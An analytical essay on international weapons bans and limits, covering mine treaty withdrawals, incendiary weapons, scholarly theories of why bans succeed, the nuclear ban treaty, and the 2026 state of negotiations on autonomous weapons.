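President Volodymyr Zelensky announced Ukraine's withdrawal from the Mine Ban Convention on June 29, 2025. Ukraine could not leave because it was already at war, so in July it notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty instead.

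Ukraine argues that circumstances have changed fundamentally since it joined the treaty. General treaty law sometimes accepts such a change as grounds for suspending an agreement, but only if the parties did not foresee it. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) calls the attempted suspension unlawful. The treaty's text supports that view, because parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use the mines, and the withdrawal clause deals expressly with states at war. That clause would have almost no effect if an invasion were enough to suspend the treaty.

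Ukraine's military argument for using mines is stronger than its legal one. It is fighting a larger army that has heavily mined Ukrainian territory, and its own mines can slow Russian infantry. But mines laid by either army are equally dangerous to civilians after the war.

#### American mine policy

In 2022 President Joe Biden limited American use of antipersonnel mines to the defense of South Korea. In November 2024 he approved sending some to Ukraine to slow Russian advances in the east, which ended a 32-year moratorium on exports. American officials stressed that these mines become inactive when their batteries run down.

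President Donald Trump's administration went further in December 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to replace Biden's policy and drop its limit on use outside Korea. Three decades of American restraint had depended largely on presidential decisions, which a successor could reverse without giving other countries notice, whereas a state leaving the treaty must wait six months.

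### Incendiary weapons under Protocol III

The worst incendiary attacks since Protocol III took effect in 1983 were in Syria, which never joined it. In August 2013 a Syrian aircraft dropped an incendiary bomb on a school in Urum al-Kubra, near Aleppo, and killed more than 30 people. Human Rights Watch documented over a hundred incendiary attacks in the war, many in populated areas. Russia, which is a party to the protocol, joined the air campaign in 2015. The next year its state television showed incendiary bombs mounted on a Russian attack aircraft at a base in Syria. Dropping them on a town would have violated the protocol, but investigators often could not tell whether a Syrian or a Russian aircraft had carried out a strike.

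In eastern Ukraine, Russian-made rockets scattered burning pieces over towns in 2014, and Russian forces fired similar rockets in 2022. The rockets were launched from the ground, so they fell under the protocol's looser rule for ground-launched weapons rather than its ban on air attacks near civilians. Since 2024 the Russian and Ukrainian armies have also used drones to pour molten metal onto enemy trenches and tree lines, which the protocol generally allows.

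Israel has joined the CCW but not Protocol III. It fired white phosphorus shells over crowded parts of Gaza in 2009, and burning fragments set fire to a United Nations compound there. In 2013 its military told Israel's supreme court that it would stop using the shells in populated areas, with two secret exceptions. Human Rights Watch verified that Israel used them over Gaza City's port and in southern Lebanon in October 2023. Even if Israel had joined the protocol, it might have had a defense, because the protocol's definition of incendiary weapons can exclude shells designed mainly to make smoke.

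Few of these attacks clearly violated Protocol III. In most cases the attacker had not joined the protocol, had launched the weapon from the ground, or had used a munition that arguably fell outside the protocol's definition of an incendiary weapon. Because the protocol leaves so much lawful, counting violations would overstate how well it has worked. In its favor, no air force has repeated the fire raids of the Second World War, although accurate bombs have also given air forces less reason to burn whole cities.

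Limits on the use of mines have held no better. Russia accepted Amended Protocol II, which requires armies to record minefields and mark or fence many of them. It has nonetheless mined large areas of Ukrainian farmland, and its troops left booby-traps in houses when they retreated in 2022.

The bans have held better than Protocol III, partly because of which states joined them. Governments that expected to need a weapon mostly declined to renounce it, so the parties to the Mine Ban Convention and the cluster munitions treaty were more likely to comply from the start. Protocol III has a more mixed membership. The bans also make violations easier to recognize, because a single mine or bomblet used by a party's forces is evidence of a breach. Proving a breach of Protocol III usually requires knowing what the target was, where the civilians were and how the weapon was delivered.

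### How much the departures matter

Finland's history supports the view that bans last only while states think they do not need the weapon. In 1997 its defense ministry considered antipersonnel mines essential against invasion, and the government did not sign the Mine Ban Treaty. Finland joined in 2012, when an invasion seemed unlikely, and destroyed its remaining mines. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the Finnish army's inspector of engineers, says Finland left the treaty partly because of discussions with Ukrainians about how mines had affected the war, as Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) reports.

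Norway, the main counterexample in the region, also borders Russia but has stayed in both treaties. Lebanon joined the Mine Ban Convention in the same period as the withdrawals, soon after Israeli forces had invaded its south. In 2008 Britain gave up cluster munitions that were still in service. These cases do not refute the view, because Norway's border with Russia is short and remote, Lebanon has suffered more from mines than it could gain from laying them, and Britain did not expect to fight for its survival. But they do suggest that governments weigh the stigma and the harm to civilians as well as military need.

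Others stress that the departures are few and regional. Five of the Mine Ban Convention's 166 parties have left, and Lebanon's accession has brought the total back up to 162. All five fear Russia and border Russia or its ally Belarus. This is reassuring about the treaty's membership but less so about whether the treaty holds under pressure, because Norway is the only party that borders Russia and fears an attack from it but still accepts the ban in full.

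Leaving the treaty has meant some expense and delay for those states. Finland wants to buy a million mines for about €100 million and does not expect production to begin until 2028. It has few foreign suppliers to choose from because most of its partners remain in the treaty and cannot make mines. But €100 million is a small sum for a national army, and a delay of a few years is tolerable unless war breaks out first.

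The cost may also fall as more states leave, because a government that leaves later could buy mines from a neighbor instead of building its own industry. Mikkonen thinks Poland and the Baltic states could be interested in Finnish mines, and about half a dozen Finnish companies could make them. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Finland and Poland plan to produce millions.

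Finland now relies on limits on mine use to protect its civilians. Mikkonen says the army will lay no live mines in peacetime, and will know where its mines are after a war and be able to clear them. The ICRC's 1996 study found that soldiers under fire rarely kept such records. Finland has a better chance than most countries of keeping them, because it would be defending its own land with plans it had drawn up in advance, but a fast invasion could still force its troops to lay mines in haste.

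## Why some weapons were banned and others were not

Governments seldom ban a weapon they think they need. Scholars who have compared weapons negotiations broadly agree on this, but perceived need does not explain every case. States banned cluster munitions while many armies still had them in service, but they did not ban napalm, which some governments no longer wanted. Scholars have therefore also looked at how a weapon injures people, how the proposed rule is worded and how states negotiate.

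### Traits of the weapon

Watts compares attempts to regulate weapons from the medieval crossbow to the nuclear bomb, and asks why some proved "regulation tolerant" and others "regulation resistant". He identifies six traits that matter: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety.

Watts thinks a weapon's effectiveness may be the most important factor in whether states ban it. Some weapons are effective because they reach enemies who were previously safe, as flamethrowers reach soldiers in bunkers. Others are effective because they can decide a war, as nuclear weapons might. States have rarely given up either kind. By contrast, gas and germs can drift back onto the army that releases them, and Watts suspects that states banned them partly because they worked poorly.

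Armies also resist losing weapons they have already bought and trained with, although the treaties on mines and cluster munitions banned weapons that were already deployed. Medical compatibility means that army surgeons can treat the wounds a weapon causes with their usual methods. States have tolerated steel fragments, for instance, but banned fragments that X-rays cannot find. Notoriety is public disgust, which may be instinctive, as with poison, or created by campaigners, as with mines.

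Disruptive weapons are less likely to be banned. States that dominate with existing weapons often try to outlaw whatever threatens their lead, as Britain did with submarines, but the states that would gain from the new weapon refuse. A weapon's novelty has no consistent effect on whether it is banned. States accepted an early ban on bombing from balloons but resisted early proposals on submarines, blinding lasers and nuclear weapons.

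Crootof, who studied only bans, reaches a similar view of effectiveness and adds that most failed bans covered weapons that were then the only means of doing something. A government may give up a useful weapon if another can do the same job. For example, an army forbidden to blind people permanently with lasers can still dazzle them.

In a later essay, Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, merged the two lists into twelve conditions that make a successful ban more likely. They fall into four groups:

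- **Military use:** the weapon is ineffective, other means can achieve the same result, and no state has yet made it part of its armed forces.
- **Familiarity:** it resembles weapons whose effects people already understand, states have regulated it or something like it before, and it is unlikely to upset the social or military order.
- **Harm:** it causes injuries that are excessive by the standards of current medical care, and it is indiscriminate by nature.
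- **Politics and drafting:** it is notorious enough to provoke a public campaign, enough states are committed to a ban, the ban is clear and narrow, and others can detect violations.

The list describes past bans better than it predicts new ones, because Crootof does not weight the conditions and some of them conflict. A weapon that no army has adopted is usually novel, so a ban proposed early tends to meet the condition on adoption but fail the one on novelty. The ban on blinding lasers suggests how to satisfy both. No army had deployed the lasers widely, but engineers and eye doctors already knew what they would do, so governments could tell what they were giving up.

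The condition about excessive injury is also weaker than it looks. Campaigners allege unnecessary suffering in nearly every case, and Crootof concludes in the longer article that the allegation does little by itself to improve a ban's chances. Crootof also concedes there that it is "not inaccurate" to see each ban as the product of its own circumstances.

### Wanting a limit and making it work

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) distinguish whether states want to limit a weapon from whether they can make a limit work, two questions that the longer lists combine.

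States want a limit when a weapon's "perceived horribleness" outweighs its military value. A weapon may seem horrible because it causes cruel injuries, harms civilians or threatens political stability. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but the states that have them keep them because nothing else gives the same advantage. Gas had some military value, since it forced enemy troops to fight in masks that restricted their sight and breathing, but most governments decided that this advantage was not worth the suffering and the risk of retaliation. Weighing horror against value explains the ban on gas better than Watts's account, which has to treat gas as nearly useless. But nobody can measure horror separately from the decision it is supposed to explain, so it is easy to conclude afterward that a banned weapon must have been horrible enough.

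Whether a limit can work depends on how clear it is, whether armed forces can obey it in practice, whether other countries can see that they do, and how many countries have to take part. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on complicated missile treaties because they needed only each other's consent. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019 after Russian violations, but by then both sides also worried that it did not bind China.

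#### Complete bans and partial limits

Scharre and Lamberth also find that complete bans have mostly held, while rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances have mostly failed in wartime. They draw on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies who cannot negotiate settle on limits that each expects the other to recognize. "No gas" is such a limit because, unlike "some gas", it doesn't leave open how much, where and against whom.

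The bombing of cities in 1940 shows how a partial limit can break down. Germany and Britain had each told their air forces to attack only military targets in the other's territory. On the night of August 24, German crews lost their way and bombed central London by mistake. Britain retaliated against Berlin, Hitler threatened to destroy British cities, and both sides soon abandoned the limit. The limit on gas was less likely to break down through this kind of accident. Leaders kept gas in central stores, so junior officers could not easily release it, and the enemy would have recognized any use as deliberate.

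Gas and bombers differed in more than the clarity of the rules. Scharre and Lamberth themselves think governments refrained from using gas mainly because they knew, after the First World War, that it would not change the outcome of a war. States have also tended to accept complete bans on weapons they valued little and only partial limits on those they valued more. The complete bans would probably have held better than the partial limits even if all the rules had been equally clear.

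For the same reason, it is hard to accept their suggestion that complete bans on submarines and military aircraft might have succeeded where limits failed. A navy facing defeat would have had as much reason to break a ban as to break the London Protocol. A ban on possession would still have delayed the use of submarines, because the navy would first have had to build them.

#### Acting early

In an essay for the Lieber Institute, Nunn puts more weight on timing. She argues that rules work best when states adopt them early, keep them narrow and write them in terms that engineers can test, as they did for undetectable fragments and blinding lasers. Once armies have stockpiled a weapon and planned around it, negotiations take longer and governments can more easily reverse the result. She cites the European withdrawals from the Mine Ban Convention as an example.

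She also blames the failings of the protocol on incendiary weapons on its definition, which covers only weapons "primarily designed" to burn. But the two protocols she admires use similar language. One covers weapons whose "primary effect" is to injure with undetectable fragments, and the other covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind. Loose wording caused more trouble in the incendiary protocol because armies wanted to keep using weapons near the edge of its definition.

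Early action is not enough on its own either, as Russia's failed proposal of 1899 to ban submarines shows.

### Campaigns and voting rules

Other explanations emphasize the people who demand a ban and the rules under which states negotiate it. These include Price's argument about stigma and the many accounts that credit nongovernmental organizations with the treaties on mines and cluster munitions. Crootof adds that support for a ban can attract more support, because a government loses less by giving up a weapon when many others do the same.

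Public pressure does not reliably explain which weapons were banned. States needed no campaign to ban undetectable fragments, and the United States renounced biological weapons mainly for military reasons. Neither the many letters about submarines in 1921 nor the photographs of napalm victims led to a ban. Campaigns seem to have mattered most when military officers disagreed about a weapon's value, as they did about mines and cluster munitions.

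Nunn calls the consensus rule a "regulatory ceiling" because the most reluctant state decides how far a treaty can go. Negotiating outside the forum removes that ceiling, but the most important states may not join the treaty. Crootof doubts that a ban counts as successful if most of the world ratifies it but the countries that make or use the weapon do not.

### Nine cases compared

The table tests these explanations on five weapons that states banned and four that they only regulated. It scores each case on six features:

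- **Low or replaceable military value:** "yes" if military assessments at the time broadly agreed that armed forces could do without the weapon, "no" if they broadly agreed that it was valuable, and "partly" if they conflicted.
- **Clear boundary:** an outsider could tell by examining an object whether the ban covered it.
- **Carve-out:** the ban, as adopted or proposed, spared related technology that armed forces valued.
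- **Harm tied to the weapon:** the harm that prompted the proposal occurs even when troops aim at a lawful target.
- **Not yet deployed:** no armed force had fielded the weapon on a large scale.
- **No veto:** a single state could not stop the others from adopting a ban.

| Weapon | Outcome | Low or replaceable value | Clear boundary | Carve-out | Harm tied to the weapon | Not yet deployed | No veto |
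|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Ban | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Undetectable fragments, 1980 | Ban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Ban | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Antipersonnel mines, 1997 | Ban | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Ban | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Submarines, 1921–36 | Limits on use | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
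| Aircraft, 1921–23 | Limits on use | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Incendiary weapons, 1980 | Limits on use | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Anti-vehicle mines, 1996–97 | Limits on use | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Some of these scores are debatable. Biological weapons get a "partly" for deployment because the United States had stockpiled them but no major army depended on them. They get a "no" for the absence of a veto because both superpowers had to agree to the treaty. Incendiaries get a "partly" for value because Britain was willing to give up napalm while its allies wanted it for attacks close to their own troops. Anti-vehicle mines get a "yes" for the absence of a veto because governments could have included them in the treaty negotiated at Oslo, where a two-thirds vote could settle disputes.

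### Military value and the veto

Two of the features, military value and the veto, account for all nine outcomes. When military assessments agreed that armed forces could do without a weapon, states banned it even though any major power could have blocked the treaty. When the assessments conflicted, states adopted a ban only where no single government could block it. When the assessments agreed that a weapon was valuable, states did not ban it, whether or not a single government could block a treaty.

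The evidence on voting rules is stronger than a count of nine cases suggests, because states tried to ban two of the weapons in both kinds of forum. The CCW's members would not ban antipersonnel mines or cluster munitions, but stand-alone conferences banned each of them less than two years later. The weapons had hardly changed in between, although new evidence had appeared about their military value and failure rates.

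The forums differed in membership as well as in voting rules. Only governments that had endorsed a comprehensive ban could vote at Oslo. A stand-alone process therefore both removes the veto and gathers states that are already inclined to agree. It is unclear which matters more, because states have never negotiated a weapons ban by majority vote with all the main military powers taking part.

A favorable forum is not enough to produce a ban. The states at Oslo were also free to ban anti-vehicle mines, but valued them too highly to do so.

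Sweden and the other states that wanted to ban napalm negotiated under the consensus rule at a time when military opinion was divided, as it later was on mines. If they had held their own conference, they might well have adopted a ban, though probably without the United States or the Soviet Union. In 1980 they had no recent example of such a conference to copy.

#### The exception of chemical weapons

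Chemical weapons, which are not in the table, do not fit this pattern neatly. The superpowers had huge stocks, and opinions differed about their value, but in 1993 states banned them completely in a treaty negotiated by consensus. This became possible because the main owners changed their minds as the Cold War ended. A disputed weapon can therefore be banned by consensus, but only if every government that could block the ban decides it can do without the weapon. That may take decades, as it did in the 68 years between the Geneva Protocol and the 1993 treaty.

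### What the other features contribute

#### Carve-outs

All five bans exempted something that armed forces valued, while no full exception of this kind was on offer for the four weapons that were not banned. No other feature separates the two groups as well, but the difference is partly a result of how negotiations work. Negotiators add exceptions as they get closer to agreement, so a treaty that succeeds will usually have more of them than a proposal that fails early.

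There is still good reason to think that exceptions help. Scharre and Lamberth report that Australia made sure the definition of cluster munitions would leave its own sensor-fuzed shells lawful. They also point out that the mine and cluster munition treaties keep their message simple by opening with an absolute promise and placing the exceptions only in the definitions. The ban can therefore create a stronger stigma than its exceptions would suggest.

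An exception to a ban works only if states can separate what they value in a technology from what does the harm. Armies could keep laser rangefinders and give up lasers designed to blind. States could not do this with submarines, because navies valued them for sinking merchant ships without warning, which was what Britain wanted to stop. An exception may also fail even when the two can be separated, as Norway found with its compromise on incendiaries.

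Each exception also weakens the rule. Crootof thinks the United States might have joined the Mine Ban Convention if the other parties had accepted some of its demands. The convention would then have gained an important member, but its ban would have been weaker.

#### Harm tied to the weapon

Every banned weapon caused harm because of its design, even when soldiers chose the right target. When the harm depends mainly on the choice of target, governments can propose rules about targets instead of a ban, as they did for submarines.

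This feature may be necessary for a ban, but it is clearly not sufficient. Napalm burns soldiers terribly even in a lawful attack, yet the rules states adopted in 1980 protected only civilians. Anti-vehicle mines kill civilians whatever the intentions of the army that laid them, and states have not banned them outright either.

#### Deployment

States can ban weapons that are already in wide use, as they did with antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions. Waiting made those bans more expensive. Parties to the Mine Ban Convention have had to destroy large stocks, and many are still clearing mined land. Once a weapon is deployed, it also has defenders in the armed forces who can cite their experience with it. Acting early may be decisive where a ban needs the consent of every major power. Blinding lasers might have been much harder to ban a few years later, after the US Army had received its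 LCMS weapons and trained soldiers to use them.

#### Clarity

How clearly a weapon can be defined does little to explain whether states banned it. Submarines were easy to define, but states did not ban them. The Biological Weapons Convention allows or forbids the same germs depending on their purpose, yet states adopted it without much difficulty. A clear definition matters more once a treaty is in force, because it makes violations easier to recognize.

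A clearly worded rule can still fail if it demands too much. The London Protocol stated plainly what a submarine had to do before sinking a merchant ship. Watts cites the American lawyer W. Hays Parks, who argued that the protocol's supporters had failed to abolish submarines and were trying to make them useless instead. A rule with that effect would give navies a strong reason to break it, even if they understood it.

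### The nuclear ban as a test

In 2015 nuclear weapons were the standard example of weapons that states would not agree to ban. Watts called them "remarkably regulation resistant", and Crootof wrote that a ban "still seems out of reach". Two years later, states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids parties to develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use these weapons. By November 2026 it had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, which together make up a majority of the world's countries, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

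The nuclear ban treaty does not fit the pattern in the nine cases. The nuclear powers consider their weapons indispensable, and at Oslo a two-thirds voting rule was not enough to ban anti-vehicle mines. The two negotiations differed in who owned the weapon. Many governments in the mine talks had anti-vehicle mines, but no nuclear-armed state took part in the talks on the nuclear treaty, so the governments that voted for it were banning a weapon they did not have.

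What matters is therefore the weapon's value to the states negotiating the ban. All of them must be able to do without the weapon under a consensus rule, or two-thirds of them under a two-thirds rule. This is the only condition that seems necessary for adopting any ban. Even if a ban is adopted, whether it binds the countries that own the weapon depends on how much they value it.

So far the nuclear treaty has not bound any of those countries. The president of the UN General Assembly told the treaty's first review conference in November 2026 that more than 12,000 warheads remained and that the total was likely to grow. The conference ended on December 4 with a declaration that called nuclear deterrence a "fallacy" and expressed alarm at countries' growing reliance on it (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). The parties adopted the declaration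 and nine decisions by consensus (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026), which is easier to reach when the main opponents have stayed outside the treaty.

Japan has not joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (Kawasaki, 2026, *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*), so horror at these weapons has not been enough to bring in even the country that suffered most from them. Japan relies on American nuclear forces for protection, which gives the weapons value to Japan even though they belong to an ally.

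Supporters hope that stigma from the nuclear ban treaty will influence the nuclear powers, as stigma from the mine ban influenced the United States to some extent. That may take decades, so five years is too short to judge the treaty. But the comparison with mines is not encouraging, because American forces could replace antipersonnel mines with other weapons, while the nuclear powers see no substitute for nuclear deterrence.

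#### The older nuclear treaty

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty has done more to restrain states. It allows five countries to have nuclear weapons, forbids its other members to acquire them, and gives those members access to peaceful nuclear technology. When it took effect in 1970, many people expected 25 to 30 nuclear powers within a few decades, but today there are nine. The other four are India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, the only country to have left it.

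The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason most of its members have no nuclear weapons, because many were protected by a nuclear-armed ally or could not easily have built a bomb. But the treaty shares several features with the successful bans. Most members gave up a weapon they had never deployed, and the treaty allowed them the civilian nuclear technology they wanted. It has been much less successful with the five recognized nuclear powers, which promised only to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

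Limits on their arsenals have not lasted either. The last treaty capping American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor.

### How far to trust the pattern

Nine cases are too few to establish a general rule, and they are not independent. The campaign against cluster munitions involved many of the same organizations and governments as the one against mines and followed the same plan. If the Ottawa process on mines had failed, the Oslo process on cluster munitions might never have happened. The sample also includes only weapons that someone seriously tried to ban. It leaves out rifles and ordinary artillery shells, which have killed far more people than most of the weapons in the table, so it probably understates how strongly military value protects a weapon.

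Another problem is that scholars judge a weapon's traits after they know what happened to it, and it is easy to call a weapon useless once armies have learned to manage without it. In 2015, Watts listed chemical weapons among those that offered too little military advantage to be worth keeping, while Crootof listed them as an exception because they had proved useful in many situations. Where possible, the scores in the table rely on assessments from before each decision, such as the Pentagon's finding in 1995 that it had no military requirement for blinding lasers, but this does not entirely remove the problem.

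Campaigns can also help to lower a weapon's perceived military value. Two groups of military experts that the ICRC consulted on antipersonnel mines reached opposite conclusions only two years apart. Between the two consultations, the ICRC had commissioned a study of the mine's record and chosen a different panel. Research on M85 bomblets similarly weakened the case for keeping modern cluster munitions. It is therefore hard to say how much credit for a ban belongs to the campaign and how much to the weapon's low military value.

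States can also come to see a weapon as more useful. Bombing from the air became harder to ban once airplanes replaced balloons, and Finland wanted antipersonnel mines again once it feared an invasion.

Watts accepts that political, cultural and historical factors may matter more than the weapon's features, and that timing and personalities can help or ruin a negotiation. The ban on blinding lasers depended partly on a Chinese company advertising its weapon in the spring before the conference, which nobody could have predicted from the weapon's features.

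## Autonomous weapons, 2013–2026

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In 2013 campaigners formed an international coalition to seek a complete ban on such weapons. Most governments that want a treaty now favor a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding.

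### From a full ban to two tiers

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity* in November 2012, calling for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" before anyone built them. In April 2013, a coalition that included veterans of the campaigns against mines and cluster munitions launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots with the same aim. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) first discussed the subject in May 2014, and a group of government experts has worked on it since 2017.

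By 2020, Human Rights Watch had counted 30 countries that called for a ban on autonomous weapons. The list included China, which wanted to ban only the use of these weapons and defined them very narrowly. The United States, Russia, Britain and Israel opposed a new treaty.

Much of the difficulty lay in defining "fully" autonomous weapons. A broad ban would have prohibited the automatic guns that many navies already had for defence against incoming missiles, while a ban limited to machines that operated without any human involvement would have covered weapons that few commanders wanted. Campaigners therefore shifted their attention from the machine to the person using it. The British group Article 36 had suggested in 2013 that states require "meaningful human control" over attacks, and in 2019 the campaign published elements of a treaty that combined a general duty to keep such control with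 bans on particular systems.

In May 2021 the ICRC called for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with limits on all others. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* welcomed both this structure and the call for new law. Experts told Defense One (2021) that the move would reshape the international debate because the ICRC has unique standing with governments. A two-tier treaty like this is harder to explain to the public than a simple ban, but a government can support it without giving up its missile defenses.

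In 2023 the CCW's members asked the expert group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the group's Dutch chair presented a draft in 2024 and kept revising it. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 said so.

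The experts agreed on a set of elements in September 2026, after American and Russian representatives had pushed to delete or weaken widely supported provisions. A person familiar with the talks described this to the Washington Post as "death by a thousand paper cuts" (cited in Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*).

### Three weapons that test the definition

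The Phalanx is an automatic gun that many navies mount on warships to shoot down missiles. Its radar detects an approaching object, and its computer uses the object's speed and course to determine whether to fire. The crew turn the gun on when they expect an attack and can turn it off. A missile skimming the waves may appear over the horizon less than two minutes before it hits, so sailors might not have time to approve each burst.

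The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that attacks when its sensors detect something matching a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The Phalanx fits this definition, although hardly anyone wants to ban it. Landmines also fit, as do the sensor-fuzed shells that the 2008 cluster munitions treaty left lawful. The treaty allowed these shells partly because they can find a single target, and the same ability makes them autonomous.

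A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it has a target. With many models, an operator watches a video feed and picks the target. Israel's Harpy searches for signals from air-defense radars and dives at one without an operator's approval. The person who launches it chooses the area and the kind of target but not the particular radar, and may not know who is near that radar. Some loitering munitions can work either way, so the same aircraft may be an autonomous weapon on only some flights.

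In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links that operators use to steer small attack drones. To get around this, an operator can mark a vehicle on the screen while the link still works. If jamming then cuts the link, software keeps the camera on the vehicle and flies the drone into it. In the ICRC's view, "locking on" to a target that a person has already chosen does not make a weapon autonomous. But once the link is gone, the operator cannot call off the attack if a child walks up to the vehicle.

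| Weapon | What a person chooses | What the weapon chooses | Autonomous under the ICRC's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx ship defense | When to switch it on and off | Which object to shoot at, and when | Yes |
| Harpy loitering munition | Area and kind of target | Which radar to attack, and when | Yes |
| Drone that has lost its radio link | The particular vehicle | How to steer the last stretch | No |

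A software update could turn the jammed drone into an autonomous weapon by letting it search for another vehicle when it loses sight of the first. The drone would look the same. Inspectors can count the submunitions in a shell, but to classify this drone they would need its code, which its owner could change after the inspection.

### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The ICRC bases its proposal on the requirement in the law of war that a person judge whether an attack is lawful. With an autonomous weapon, that person must judge every possible strike before switching the weapon on, without knowing when, where or whom it will strike. The ICRC concludes that a commander can do this only under strict limits.

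The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain, as well as those "designed or used" to target people. It argues that a general target profile cannot account for changes in whether a person may lawfully be attacked. A soldier becomes unlawful to attack as soon as he surrenders or is badly wounded, and a civilian who picks up a rifle to fight may lose protection only while fighting. A tank, by contrast, usually remains a military target until the weapon reaches it.

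Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful under several restrictions:

- They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. A truck or a house, which becomes a target only because of how someone is using it, would be off limits.
- Users would have to limit how long the weapon operates, over what area and how many times it can strike.
- Users could activate it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
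- A person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and shut it down. If that were not feasible, the weapon would need to destroy or disable itself.

The Phalanx could probably meet these conditions on a warship at sea. A Harpy could meet them over an isolated air-defense site but not over a city.

It is unclear which weapons the ICRC's recommended prohibition on unpredictable weapons would cover. The ICRC is especially concerned about weapons that keep learning after activation, because they may attack in ways nobody foresaw. But its recommendations also list weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely to be unpredictable, without specifying that they must keep learning after activation. A drone that recognizes tanks usually relies on a model that engineers trained before launch and that does not change in flight, but the engineers often cannot explain why it mistook a tractor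 for a tank. The prohibition would cover many of the autonomous drones that armies are now developing if it is read broadly, but if it is read narrowly, it would cover only weapons that learn during an attack, which few armies seem to want.

The ICRC supports its case for banning autonomous weapons that target people by noting that earlier treaties, such as those on mines and lasers, often protected people more strictly than objects. But states drew this distinction partly because armies valued the weapons that remained legal.

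### What governments mean by two tiers

States that support two tiers can still disagree widely about which weapons belong in the banned tier. France, Germany and five other European states proposed one two-tier version in 2022. The United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea proposed another in 2023. In 2018 and again in 2022, China described the weapons it considered unacceptable. The last column of the table applies each proposal to a hypothetical drone that recognizes soldiers and attacks them.

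| Proposal | What it would ban | Drone that hunts soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC, 2021 | Unpredictable weapons and those that target people | Banned |
| France, Germany and others, 2022 | Weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command | Probably allowed if a commander set its limits |
| China, 2018 and 2022 | Lethal weapons that need no human, cannot be stopped, strike indiscriminately and teach themselves | Allowed if an operator could stop it |
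| United States, Britain and others, 2023 | Weapons that cannot be used within the existing law of war | Allowed if it could tell soldiers from civilians |

Only the ICRC's proposal would clearly ban the drone. The American and British version mostly restates existing law, so a weapon that is lawful today would stay lawful. China's version bans only weapons that meet a demanding list of conditions, so an army could avoid the ban by fitting an off switch. The French and German version adds a duty to keep weapons under human command, but an army that already gives its drones orders and boundaries might not have to change much.

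### The review conference of November 2026

In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC asked states to conclude negotiations on new rules by 2026. Negotiations had not begun when they repeated their appeal in August 2026, warning, "We are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line," according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). The CCW's review conference, due to open in Geneva on November 16, would decide the next steps.

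In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a new protocol. They wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a finished draft that year. On October 23 Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

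| | Seven states' proposal | Schialer's draft | Mandate adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Negotiate a protocol | Negotiate a protocol | "Elaborate" an international instrument |
| Time | 25 days in 2027 | 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 | 2027 and 2028 |
| Result | Draft protocol in 2027 | Draft protocol by 2028 | A text whose legal force states will decide later |

On October 29 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it, while China, Britain, France and Germany did not.

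The vote overstates support for a treaty, because an "instrument" can also be a set of voluntary guidelines. Løvold says 130 countries favor a new treaty, but these must include some outside the CCW, which has only 128 members. At the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That was more than three quarters of the membership, but the conference made decisions by consensus.

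The United States argued for voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and said the law of war already covered the technology, according to Jurist. The majority replied that states had not written those laws with automated targeting in mind.

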